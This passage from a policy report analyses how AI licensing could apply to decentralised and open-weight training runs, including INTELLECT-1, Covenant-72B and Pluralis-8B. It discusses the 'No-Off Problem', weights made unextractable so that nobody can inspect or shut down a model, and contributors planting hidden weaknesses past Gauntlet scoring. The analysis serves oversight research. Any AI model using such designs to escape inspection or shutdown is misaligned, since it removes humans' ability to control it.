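Regulators would also have little control over models this small through hardware. Black and colleagues estimated that the most economical way to run GPT-NeoX-20B was on two high-end gaming graphics cards or one workstation card. Retraining it for a new purpose takes considerably more hardware, so a regulator would be more likely to notice people who modify a large model than people who only use it.

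EleutherAI now works on safeguards for open-weight models that are meant to survive fine-tuning (further training by a user) and other direct access to the weights. With FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, it also runs an accelerator programme for building safety into such models during their initial training. If these methods prove reliable, an authority could make them a condition of the licence and check them before release, while it still has some power over the developer. If users can remove the safeguards, requiring them would not help the authority.

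### Exempting volunteer groups

Black and colleagues argued for publishing GPT-NeoX-20B because researchers outside a few companies could not otherwise study large models properly. They cited research that earlier open releases had made possible, including papers on how models memorise their training data. They also thought companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model. They found it curious that opponents of release did not propose to stop using such models themselves.

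The papers that Black and colleagues cite support their point about research well. Their point about individuals is weaker, because even if companies misuse a model more often, one individual might still use it to do something catastrophic. Black and colleagues said their case depended on the circumstances of this release, and did not claim that every model should be public. They asked other developers to think carefully about their own circumstances.

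EleutherAI's later work suggests that small models are enough for much of this research. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was joint sixth among freely available language models, and the group concluded that researchers no longer depended on it for access to large ones. It turned to Pythia, a set of smaller models published with intermediate checkpoints so that researchers can study how a model changes during training. EleutherAI released the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text, in June 2025 and published a retrospective on its summer research programme in May 2026. It also develops software for testing models and helped found a coalition on evaluation with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. An exemption for small training runs would protect nearly all of this work, and regulators would not have to decide who counts as a volunteer.

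Exempting a group from licensing because its members are volunteers would be open to abuse. The CoreWeave agreement shows how, although nothing suggests bad faith. CoreWeave lent the processors, volunteers trained the model, and CoreWeave's own service offered it a week before the weights were published. A company that wanted to avoid licensing could do the same with a far larger model, and the developer on paper would be a group of volunteers. The company could encourage its engineers to join in the evenings, since people joined just by saying they had, and then take the weights when the group published them.

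A regulator could close much of this gap by counting all the compute, whoever paid for it, and by denying the exemption if a sponsor gets the model early or on better terms than the public. GPT-NeoX-20B would have failed the second test because its sponsor, CoreWeave, got the model a week before the public, though EleutherAI could have passed by asking CoreWeave to wait.

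## Training over the internet: INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

The volunteers who trained GPT-NeoX-20B lived far apart, but all their processors were in twelve servers that CoreWeave could have switched off. The language models INTELLECT-1 (2024) and Covenant-72B (2026) were trained on processors that were themselves far apart. Firms and individuals supplied the hardware, and the machines exchanged their results over the internet. A company organised each run. Prime Intellect approved the contributors to INTELLECT-1 in advance, whereas Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join the Covenant-72B run.

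### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Machines that train copies of one model normally exchange results after every batch to keep the copies identical. Each machine sends its gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to correct that weight based on the machine's batch.

For a model with 10 billion weights, the list takes up 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives speeds of up to 3.2 terabits per second inside a data centre and as little as 500 megabits per second between the project's sites. One copy of the list would take a tenth of a second over the faster link and nearly 11 minutes over the slower one. INTELLECT-1's machines took about 23 seconds to process a batch, so if they had sent the list over the slower link after each batch, they would have spent almost all their time waiting.

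Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters trained on machines that upload at 60 megabits per second, a typical consumer speed. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo: many local steps, then one exchange

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes exchanges much rarer. A round of training has five steps:

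1. All the machines start with the same weights.
2. Each machine trains alone for many batches and corrects its own copy after each one.
3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result, known as a pseudo-gradient, is its total change over the round.
4. The machines average their pseudo-gradients.
5. Every machine applies the average to the starting weights, so they all begin the next round with the same model.

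The last step also uses momentum, a running total of past changes that builds up when successive rounds push a weight in the same direction. If θ is the shared weights, Δ the average pseudo-gradient and m the momentum, the update is:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here β sets how slowly old changes fade and α sets the size of the step. Momentum matters a good deal. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports one test in which removing it raised the final loss (a measure of prediction error) from 2.76 to 2.87.

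When machines train alone for long stretches, the model ends up slightly worse, and the effect grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, a run on 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a centralised run to reach the same quality. DiLoCo also doesn't make each message smaller, since machines still send a number for every weight in each exchange.

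### SparseLoCo: send the largest changes and keep the rest

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, shrinks the message as well. Each machine trains alone as in DiLoCo and works out its total change. It adds this to a remainder left over from earlier rounds, which it first reduces by 5 percent. It then divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers, picks the largest few in each block and rounds each of them to one of four levels. It sends only those, and whatever it did not send becomes the new remainder:

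sent = round(largest(βe + Δ))

e ← βe + Δ − sent

In these formulas, e is the machine's remainder, Δ is its own change and β is 0.95. A weight that needs a small correction in every round still gets corrected, because its remainder grows until it is among the largest in its block. Sarfi and colleagues argue that the remainder works much like momentum, which SparseLoCo drops. When they kept DiLoCo's momentum and sent fewer numbers, the model got considerably worse.

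Covenant AI sent 64 numbers from each block of 4,096. Each number took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so the 64 numbers took 896 bits in total. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as much.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training a model with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both ran on eight machines that exchanged results after every 15 batches. Each total below is the number of exchanges multiplied by the message size.

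| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total sent | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | about 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 163 | 17 MB | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending nearly 900 times less data. The experiments used small models, with at most 2 billion parameters, and two of the four authors work at Covenant AI, which relies on the method. Covenant-72B was a much larger test, but nobody trained the same model in the ordinary way for comparison.

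### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. The run began with four servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and peaked at 14 servers, or 112 chips. Over the run, thirty contributors supplied hardware in North America, Europe and Asia.

The servers used DiLoCo with 100 batches per round. Each round of training took about 38 minutes, and the servers rounded their changes to 8 bits before sending them. An exchange typically took under two minutes when all the servers were in the United States and nearly eight when they were on three continents. Even then, the processors were training 83 percent of the time.

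In their acknowledgements, Jaghouar and colleagues thank companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, and contributors identified only by handles such as "kiteman" and "washout_segment_0b". Prime Intellect may know more about these people than it published. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes INTELLECT-1 as open only to approved ("whitelisted") participants, so Prime Intellect did choose whom to admit.

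The run also had a technical centre. All the servers were on one private network, and each sent a signal every two seconds to a central store that tracked which servers were present. The system removed any server that sent no signal for six seconds. When a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model from one of them. Once, four of twelve servers dropped out together, and the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

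*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, classifies INTELLECT-1 as community-driven and Meta's Llama 3 as organisational. The label fits how the hardware was supplied, but the community had little say in the model. Prime Intellect chose the architecture and the mix of training text, and changed the mix about 80 percent of the way through because the model was already doing well on code. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights, and Prime Intellect chose a schedule for it that could be lengthened or shortened depending on how much hardware people offered. After the shared run, the developers carried out 16 rounds of fine-tuning and eight of training on human preferences, then merged the resulting models using software from Arcee AI.

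Prime Intellect trains only some of its models over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, it used more than 800 nodes to produce practice answers for an existing model, but Epoch AI notes that it trained INTELLECT-3, a larger fine-tuning project, centrally. An entity licence held by Prime Intellect could cover all three INTELLECT models, whereas a special rule for internet training would not cover INTELLECT-3.

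Nous Research, another company, trained its 40-billion-parameter model Psyche Consilience on machines that exchanged compressed updates after every batch, using a method called DeMo, instead of training alone for long stretches. Like Prime Intellect, it restricted who could contribute, so either company could have refused a contributor that a regulator objected to.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI finished Covenant-72B in March 2026, after training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes (30 batches) and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. At that pace, the roughly 6,190 rounds would have taken about three months without interruptions, long enough for a regulator to learn of the run and act before it ended.

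BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the contributors as anonymous miners on home internet connections. Lidin and colleagues assume speeds of 500 megabits per second down and 110 up in their timing figures, which would fit a good home connection. But each contributor needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which are made for data centres, so entry was open mainly to people who owned or could rent an expensive server.

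The shared update had room for 20 contributions per round and included 16.9 on average. About 24 contributors were active at a time, so there were usually a few in reserve. Over the whole run, Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 network identifiers. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identifier can pass from one participant to another. But one person can register several identifiers, so there could have been fewer than 70 people.

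Lidin and colleagues compared models by giving them the same tests without worked examples. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, where guessing gets about 25 percent of answers right.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could contribute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 24.2 |
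| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta only | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the strongest of the three internet-trained models. But it still trails LLaMA-2-70B, an old baseline that Meta released in July 2023, on several of the other tests. These include HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3), in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Covenant AI produced a competent model despite open entry, but the comparison gives no reason to think it could match the leading companies of 2026.

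### How Gauntlet selects contributions

Covenant AI did not know whether its contributors were honest or competent, so it needed an automatic way to reject bad work. It used Gauntlet, a scoring system that runs on Bittensor. Fortune (2025) describes Bittensor as a cryptocurrency network that Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded in 2019. The network pays participants in tokens and is divided into subnets, each devoted to one kind of task. Covenant AI ran the training on Subnet 3.

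Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain Gauntlet and report an earlier run that produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A computer called a validator has its own copy of the model. It applies a contributor's change to that copy and measures the effect on a random sample of text:

loss score = loss before the change − loss after the change

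A positive score means the change improved the model. Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator has time to test only a few contributors in each (five in the earlier run). It therefore ranks those it has tested and updates a long-term rating for each, similar to a chess rating, so that contributors can be compared even if they were never tested in the same round.

A contributor could skip the training, copy someone else's change and still get a good loss score. To catch this, the validator assigns each contributor text to train on in each round. It then checks whether the contributor's change helps more on that text than on random text, as it should if the contributor did the training. To get the final score, the validator multiplies the long-term rating by a running average of these checks.

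The validator also does quicker checks on many more contributors. Each must upload its change on time and in the right format, along with a few of its current model weights, which show whether its copy is out of sync. In the earlier run, each failure cut a contributor's running average by a quarter, so four in a row would leave less than a third of it. Only the 15 best contributors counted towards the next update, all equally. For Covenant-72B, each update used at most 20 contributors, and the system scaled each change so that an unusually large one could not dominate.

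Pay depended on the same scores, but the earlier system squared them before dividing the tokens. Someone with ten processors would therefore earn more by combining them into one entry than by registering ten separate ones. Contributors could alter their own software, but anyone who ignored the validator's list of accepted changes would end up with a different model and soon lose their rating and income.

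Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious contributors, and that one bad change can get through before the contributor's score falls. A contributor who wanted to plant a hidden weakness could do useful work most of the time and keep a high score. The scores measure how well the model predicts text, so somebody would still have to test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

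Bittensor lets several validators score the same work and combines their scores, giving more influence to validators with more stake (tokens they have put at risk). In the earlier run, however, only the validator with the most stake specified which contributors were accepted and where the official checkpoint was. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and suggested that later versions could divide the job among validators. That validator was the nearest thing to a central server, so a regulator would have wanted to know who operated it.

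*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) studied nearly two years of data from all active subnets and found that stake strongly predicted earnings and that the network rewarded performance only weakly. These results are for the network as a whole, so Gauntlet may reward good work more than average.

### What Covenant AI decided

Covenant AI made the main decisions about the model, although it did not choose the contributors:

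- The design: 80 layers, about 72.7 billion parameters, and an architecture similar to Llama 3.
- The data: web text for most of the run, then about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material with more code, mathematics and instructions. The company prepared all of it and put it online for contributors to download.
- The learning rates: the company held one of them steady for a time because fewer contributors had joined than it needed, and lowered another when the model stopped improving.
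- The fine-tuning: after the shared run, the company trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens by itself.

The choice of data visibly affected the result. Just before training on the higher-quality material began, the model scored 62.5 on MMLU, below LLaMA-2-70B. Ninety rounds later, it scored 67.1. The contributors supplied the computing power to train on text the company had selected.

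An entity licence could therefore make Covenant AI responsible for assessing the risks before a run, refusing to include certain data, testing the checkpoints and stopping the preparation of new text if it found a problem. The company would have more trouble reporting the compute. In the earlier run, contributors could process more text than the standard software required, and Lidin and colleagues could only estimate the total at between 100 and 200 billion tokens. Since training compute is proportional to tokens, the compute figure would be just as uncertain.

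### The break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, claimed that one person, Steeves, controlled the supposedly decentralised network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people share the account that authorises upgrades to Bittensor's software, and each upgrade needs signatures from more than one of them. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked.

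He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending emissions (the newly created tokens that pay participants in the company's subnets), taking away its power to moderate its own chat channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and conspicuously selling tokens during disagreements.

Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because they were not running, and that any holder's sale affects emissions in the same way. The sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, and said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure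 meant. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations. Both men had money at stake. CryptoPotato's *Bittensor (TAO) Collapses 20% Daily* repeats an X user's claim that Covenant AI sold 37,000 of Bittensor's TAO tokens, worth over $10 million, as it left.

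The two accounts of the emissions partly agree, because Steeves accepts that his sales affected the payments and denies only that he used a special power. If he is right, a large investor can reduce the pay of everyone working on a training run just by selling tokens, without holding any office in the network. A regulator could then reduce that pay by ordering such an investor to sell, though other investors might buy the tokens and restore it. If Dare is right, Steeves can do much more than that, and he would be an obvious person for a regulator to send an order to.

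TAO Daily, an outlet sympathetic to Bittensor, reports that Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within four days under the name Teutonic, with a new training mechanism. He announced that Teutonic would train a model with 1 trillion parameters, about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz wrote on 22 April that the plan allowed roughly four weeks for this. The trillion-parameter model was still a goal at that point, and according to another TAO Daily headline, Teutonic was preparing a model with only 24 billion parameters.

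Covenant AI said it would continue decentralised training elsewhere. Two of its researchers, Amir Sarfi and Joel Lidin, still listed Covenant AI as their affiliation in a July 2026 revision of the SparseLoCo paper.

The dispute also prompted proposals to limit what founders can do. Steeves said Bittensor would introduce "lock-based subnet ownership", which ties control of a subnet to how long its owners commit their tokens. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that the team behind Chutes, another subnet, offered to help others set up smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) to protect their projects from a founder acting alone. Such contracts could protect contributors and investors from a founder's bad decisions, but they could also prevent a founder from obeying a lawful order to stop.

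### Whom a regulator could license or stop

Prime Intellect could have held the licence for INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI the licence for Covenant-72B. Each designed its model and could have answered for that design. Covenant AI's position was weaker because it depended on a network it did not run and on contributors it had not approved. Licensing the three people who authorise Bittensor's upgrades would be a poor substitute. They did not design the model, and they would also become responsible for every other subnet.

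An order during the run would have had very different effects depending on who received it.

| Recipient of the order | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The organised run ends, since the company manages admission and the central services | The company stops supplying data and changing settings, but others could try to continue |
| The main validator's operator | No such role | Selection stops until another validator takes over |
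| The people who control network upgrades | No such role | Uncertain: Dare says Steeves can cut off a subnet, and Steeves denies it |
| One contributor | The run loses one server | A contributor in reserve takes the place |

People who wanted to continue Covenant-72B against the company's wishes would have needed the unfinished model, and would also have had to agree on a validator, find suitable text, choose the learning rates and keep the payments going. Steeves's quick relaunch of Subnet 3 suggests that a network with money and willing contributors can find a new organiser. But he replaced Covenant AI's mechanism instead of continuing its work, so losing the original company may still delay a project a lot.

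Several states could have acted against INTELLECT-1. The company's home state could have sent it an order, and each of the five countries with servers could have acted against the servers on its territory. For Covenant-72B, the blockchain recorded contributors' identifiers but not where they lived. Their changes all passed through storage from Cloudflare, an American company, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in the Gauntlet paper that this made the system dependent on its cloud provider. The United States could have interrupted the run by ordering Cloudflare to close the accounts, wherever the contributors were. This would probably have delayed the run rather than stopped it permanently, because the software works with other storage services of the same standard type.

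A licensing authority could require an organiser to identify its contributors, as INTELLECT-1's approval system would have allowed. A run like Covenant-72B has about 20 places per round and needs expensive hardware, so the organiser would have to check dozens of people, not thousands. It would also have to repeat the checks whenever an identifier changed hands. Covenant AI would object that open entry was the purpose of the project. Its researchers argue that a list of approved contributors does not let everyone take part in building large models. A regulator could answer that INTELLECT-1 brought in 30 independent contributors despite requiring approval, and that an organiser can check someone's identity without judging whether they deserve to join.

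Identity checks would not keep the weights secret. Every contributor to either run needed a complete copy of the current model, so dozens of parties had one before the release. Neither company could have honestly promised a regulator to protect the weights against theft. Both also published their final weights and intermediate checkpoints, so revoking a licence afterwards could affect only their later runs. Pluralis Research, another company that trains models over the internet, divides the weights among its contributors so that none has the whole model.

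## Pluralis-8B, a model that no contributor holds whole

Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Each machine that joined the run held only one part of the model. Pluralis wants eventually to train models that nobody can assemble outside the network. No one would then have a complete set of weights to give to a regulator.

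### Seven stages, workers and trainers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, changes the numbers and passes them on. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis divided a stack of 32 layers into seven successive stages. The first and last stages have six layers each, and the five middle stages have four each.

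The system, Agora, uses two kinds of computer. A worker has a graphics processor and holds a copy of one stage. A trainer holds none of the model's weights, but has the training text and sends it through the stages:

1. The trainer sends a passage to a worker in the first stage, which returns its results.
2. The trainer forwards those results to a worker in the second stage, and continues in this way until the last stage measures the prediction error.
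3. The trainer goes back through the same workers in reverse order, and each one calculates how its own weights should change.
4. When the workers in a stage have processed 2,048 passages between them, each adjusts its weights.

Several workers hold copies of each stage. The trainer gives more work to the faster workers and skips any that have failed. The copies diverge because they train on different passages, so every 20 steps the workers in a stage average 5 percent of their weights. They average a different 5 percent each time and cover the whole stage in 400 steps.

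Dividing a model this way lets people contribute with much smaller machines than DiLoCo or SparseLoCo would need for a model of the same size, but the stages have to send each other their intermediate results. A passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 megabits of these results at each boundary. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for contributors, one transfer would take over three seconds, while a worker in a middle stage typically computed for 0.28 seconds at a time. Pluralis therefore restricted the model's weights so that workers could send a hundredth as many numbers and the receiver could still reconstruct the results exactly.

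### The run

Pluralis trained the model on its own machines for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, then opened the run to the public. Over 40 days, the model trained on 500 billion tokens, and 330 contributor nodes (individual machines) took part. Most had gaming or workstation graphics cards. Pluralis turned away nearly all data-centre hardware, partly to test the system under difficult conditions.

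The network allowed about 60 contributor nodes at a time. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures, including machines that left and returned. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the prediction error rose, then fell back within a few thousand steps.

Per unit of rated computing power, the run processed tokens at 63 percent of the rate of a centralised cluster of H100 chips training a similar model. Its prediction error stayed slightly above that of a 27,000-step centralised comparison run. That run used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not any loss of quality from the compression itself.

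Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. Avraham and colleagues calculate that their method should become easier as models get larger. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so a slow connection delays training less. But a larger model may also need more stages, and each extra stage adds a round trip to every passage. They have not tested the calculation on a model larger than Pluralis-8B.

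### What Pluralis operated

Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, meaning that people could join without personal approval if their machines met the technical rules. They also concede that "this run was not decentralized". Pluralis operated several parts that the run could not do without:

- **Admission:** a server called the Authorizer checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it to a stage and gave it a signed credential. Other machines rejected anyone without one. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel a contributor by refusing to renew theirs.
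- **The first and last stages:** these ran on 24 Pluralis machines and were closed to contributors. Pluralis also had four machines in each middle stage.
- **Averaging:** contributors sent their weights to Pluralis machines, which calculated the averages and sent back corrections.
- **Checkpoints:** Pluralis machines saved the model every 500 steps, and new contributors downloaded their stage from the company's cloud storage.
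- **Monitoring:** the company tracked which machines were present, how much work they did and whether training was going well.

Pluralis also chose the design and the training text. It planned the learning rate for 154,900 steps but ended the run after 60,000.

No contributor ever possessed the full weights, because 12 of the 32 layers ran only on Pluralis's machines. Avraham and colleagues claim that this holds for every party, but Pluralis had machines in all seven stages, so it could apparently have assembled the whole model at any time.

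If contributors could join every stage, one might collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining until the network had assigned it to each stage. Repeat visits were common in the Pluralis-8B run. Pluralis admitted machines from 208 internet addresses, 106 of them more than once.

### Making stolen parts incompatible

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against this kind of theft. Neighbouring stages would regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out, so parts copied at different times would no longer fit together.

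Suppose one stage ends by multiplying a number by 3 and the next begins by multiplying it by 4, so together they multiply it by 12. The first change doubles the 3 and halves the 4, giving 6 and 2. The second change multiplies the 6 by 5 and divides the 2 by 5, giving 30 and 0.4. The product is still 12 after each change, but a thief who copied the 6 after the first change and the 0.4 after the second would have stages that multiply by 2.4.

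In a real model, the multiplier is a random matrix T, a square table of numbers that has an inverse. If V is the last set of weights in one stage and U the first set in the next, the change is:

V ← VT

U ← T⁻¹U

The product VU stays the same because T and T⁻¹ cancel. Both stages then discard T. For a small model such as Llama 3.2 1B, T is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix of about 4.2 million numbers, so a thief could not realistically guess it. Long and colleagues also propose a waiting period for anyone who rejoins, because each participant sees the latest T and could use it to match parts from two consecutive versions.

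In tests, 10,000 successive changes had almost no effect on the output of two small models at 32-bit precision. The researchers also tried to rebuild a model as a thief might, by joining parts from different versions and retraining the result. The joined model initially performed about as badly as an untrained one, and retraining it to a fixed standard took at least 60 percent of the compute needed to train a model from scratch.

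That would deter most thieves if the original training was very expensive, but it doesn't meet Pluralis's own earlier definition, which required that extracting a usable model take more compute than training one from scratch (Long 2024, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*). The tests were also simulations on single machines, and the method assumes that most participants are honest. Avraham and colleagues don't list the method among the settings for Pluralis-8B, so the company apparently trained that model without it.

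Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method would prevent people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone host a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements for outsiders to check. A regulator could still send the model prompts through the network and study its outputs, but it could not examine the weights for hidden behaviour or retrain a private copy to see what abilities a determined user might bring out.

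### Owning a share of a model

Pluralis wants to keep the weights inside the network so that it can reward contributors. Long, who works at the company, argues that volunteers alone cannot supply enough computing power to compete with large companies. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in March 2020. The H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would have provided roughly 350 exaFLOPS.

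Payment can attract far more hardware. Long estimates that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what Meta's chips would draw. But Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point operations, so its electricity use is a poor guide to how much computing power a paid network could gather for AI.

Long proposes giving contributors ownership of the model in proportion to the computing they supply. They would receive transferable credentials, and no one could use the model without them. The model would stay divided among the participants' machines, which would answer users' requests together. If someone extracted the weights and ran them more cheaply in a data centre, the credentials would lose most of their value.

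In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business, the company holds the licence and its managers carry out a regulator's orders. Contributors to a model like this would share its value much as shareholders do, but none of them could hand it over or delete it. An owner could erase the stage on their own machine, but other machines would still have copies. The owners could also change from day to day, and some might have bought their credentials without ever running a worker.

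Making all the owners joint licensees would therefore work much less well than it would for a university consortium, where at least one partner can switch off the supercomputer. A state could ban trade in the credentials, which would make contributing less profitable, but it could not require an owner to do something the software makes impossible.

### The no-off problem

Long uses the term "No-Off Problem" for the inability of any one party to halt a collectively trained model. He argues that decentralised development would still be safer overall than leaving the most advanced models to a few companies, because it would be more transparent, spread decisions among more people and widen access. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a position paper, also concludes that decentralisation "reduces rather than increases" the risk from frontier models.

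Kryś and colleagues worry instead that decentralised training would make it harder to shut down a dangerous model. A peer-to-peer network that can recover from a machine's failure can also recover if the police unplug a machine.

Long's claim about transparency is only partly convincing. Pluralis published Agora's code and showed its run's progress on a public website, which is more than most companies do during training. But unextractable weights would be closed even to the people who trained the model, whereas a company with a conventional model can let an inspector examine it.

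Shared decisions could stop one reckless director from misusing a model, but they could also delay an urgent shutdown, because the owners would have to agree to switch off something that earns them money. Wider access reduces dependence on a few companies, but it does not help once a model has proved dangerous. Kryś and colleagues have the stronger case on licensing, because withdrawing a licence has little effect if the activity continues.

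A regulator could still disable a divided model by shutting down all the machines that hold one stage, because the model needs every stage to work. In the Pluralis-8B run, the loss of many machines from one middle stage around step 38,000 slowed the entire network. If the stages also kept changing their weights, as Long and colleagues propose, an old copy of the missing stage would no longer fit, and the network would need an up-to-date backup to recover.

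If the seven stages were the same size, a regulator would have to reach about a seventh of the machines, provided it knew which ones to target. Long and colleagues plan to assign machines to stages at random without revealing their stage, which would make targeting harder. The machines could also be in many countries.

### The five questions

The answers are very different for the Pluralis-8B run and for the network without an operator that Pluralis hopes to build.

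| | Pluralis-8B | Network without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who could hold the licence? | Pluralis | Possibly the software's authors before launch, but no obvious holder afterwards |
| Who controls the run? | Pluralis | The software's rules and whoever can change them |
| Would an order stop it? | Yes, if Pluralis obeyed | Only if it reached every copy of one stage, or enough participants left |
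| Which state could act? | The company's home state, or a state with power over its cloud providers | Each state, against machines on its own territory |
| What would revocation achieve after training? | It could stop later runs, and keep the weights private if Pluralis had not released them | Little, as long as enough machines kept serving the model |

Pluralis could have stopped the run at once by switching off its machines in the first or last stage, since every passage had to go through both. Contributors who wanted to continue would have had at most the five middle stages, and would have needed to train replacements for the other 12 layers and for the parts that convert words into numbers and back. Contributors to Covenant-72B could have carried on much more easily because each had the full model.

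Pluralis could also have met reporting duties that would have been difficult for Covenant AI. It measured the total compute at 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. The usual rule of thumb gives a lower figure, 2.6 × 10²², possibly in part because it leaves out the calculations that Agora's workers repeat during the backward pass. The company had an account for each contributor and a record of their machines. But Avraham and colleagues thank 176 node operators, many of whom they do not know personally, so a regulator that wanted real names would also have needed Pluralis to check identities.

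A licensing authority could preserve this control by requiring the developer to keep at least one stage entirely on its own machines. The developer could then always stop the model, and contributors could still supply most of the computing power. In the Pluralis-8B run, the first and last stages together made up only about 30 percent of the pooled capacity. But the condition would defeat the purpose of collective ownership, because a company that held the only copies of a stage could shut out the other owners at any time. Pluralis would probably have to choose between such a licence and its plan for a network without an operator.

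### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT, a much smaller project, also aims to train a model collectively on participants' own computers. According to the model card for its *Crowd-v1*, participants download the same random starting weights and then train them together. The card lists the size as about 657 million parameters in one place and 502 million in another. Unlike Pluralis, CrowdGPT gives each participant the whole model.

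The card names the author only as "Vxtzq". A regulator could ask Hugging Face or GitHub, which host the project's files, for the person's account details. Deleting the files would not prevent a restart, because anyone with the published program can produce the same starting weights again by running it with a fixed setting.

CrowdGPT also makes it unclear when development begins. The author chose the design and wrote the software that the participants run. But an untrained model has no abilities, so publishing one is harmless in itself, and the author could say that the participants do all the training. A licence requirement that began with the first training step would have to specify whether it applied to the author, the participants or both.

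## How large these projects are against licensing thresholds

CrowdGPT is probably too small to need a licence under any scheme that starts at a compute threshold. The thresholds that come up most often are 10²⁴ FLOP in a draft international treaty, 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act, and 10²⁶ in American laws and bills. Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet-trained models described so far, used about half the compute of the lowest threshold. Some better-organised projects have already passed that threshold.

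### Training compute by project

The rule of thumb from the first section (6 × parameters × training tokens) puts Covenant-72B's training compute at 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table applies the same rule to five other models, using 176 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens for BLOOM. The last three columns show how many times more compute each project would need to reach a threshold.

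| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | To reach 10²⁴ | To reach 10²⁵ | To reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 39× | 390× | 3,900× |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 17× | 170× | 1,700× |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3.5× | 35× | 350× |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.6× | 26× | 260× |
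| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.1× | 21× | 210× |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | passed | 1.6× | 16× |

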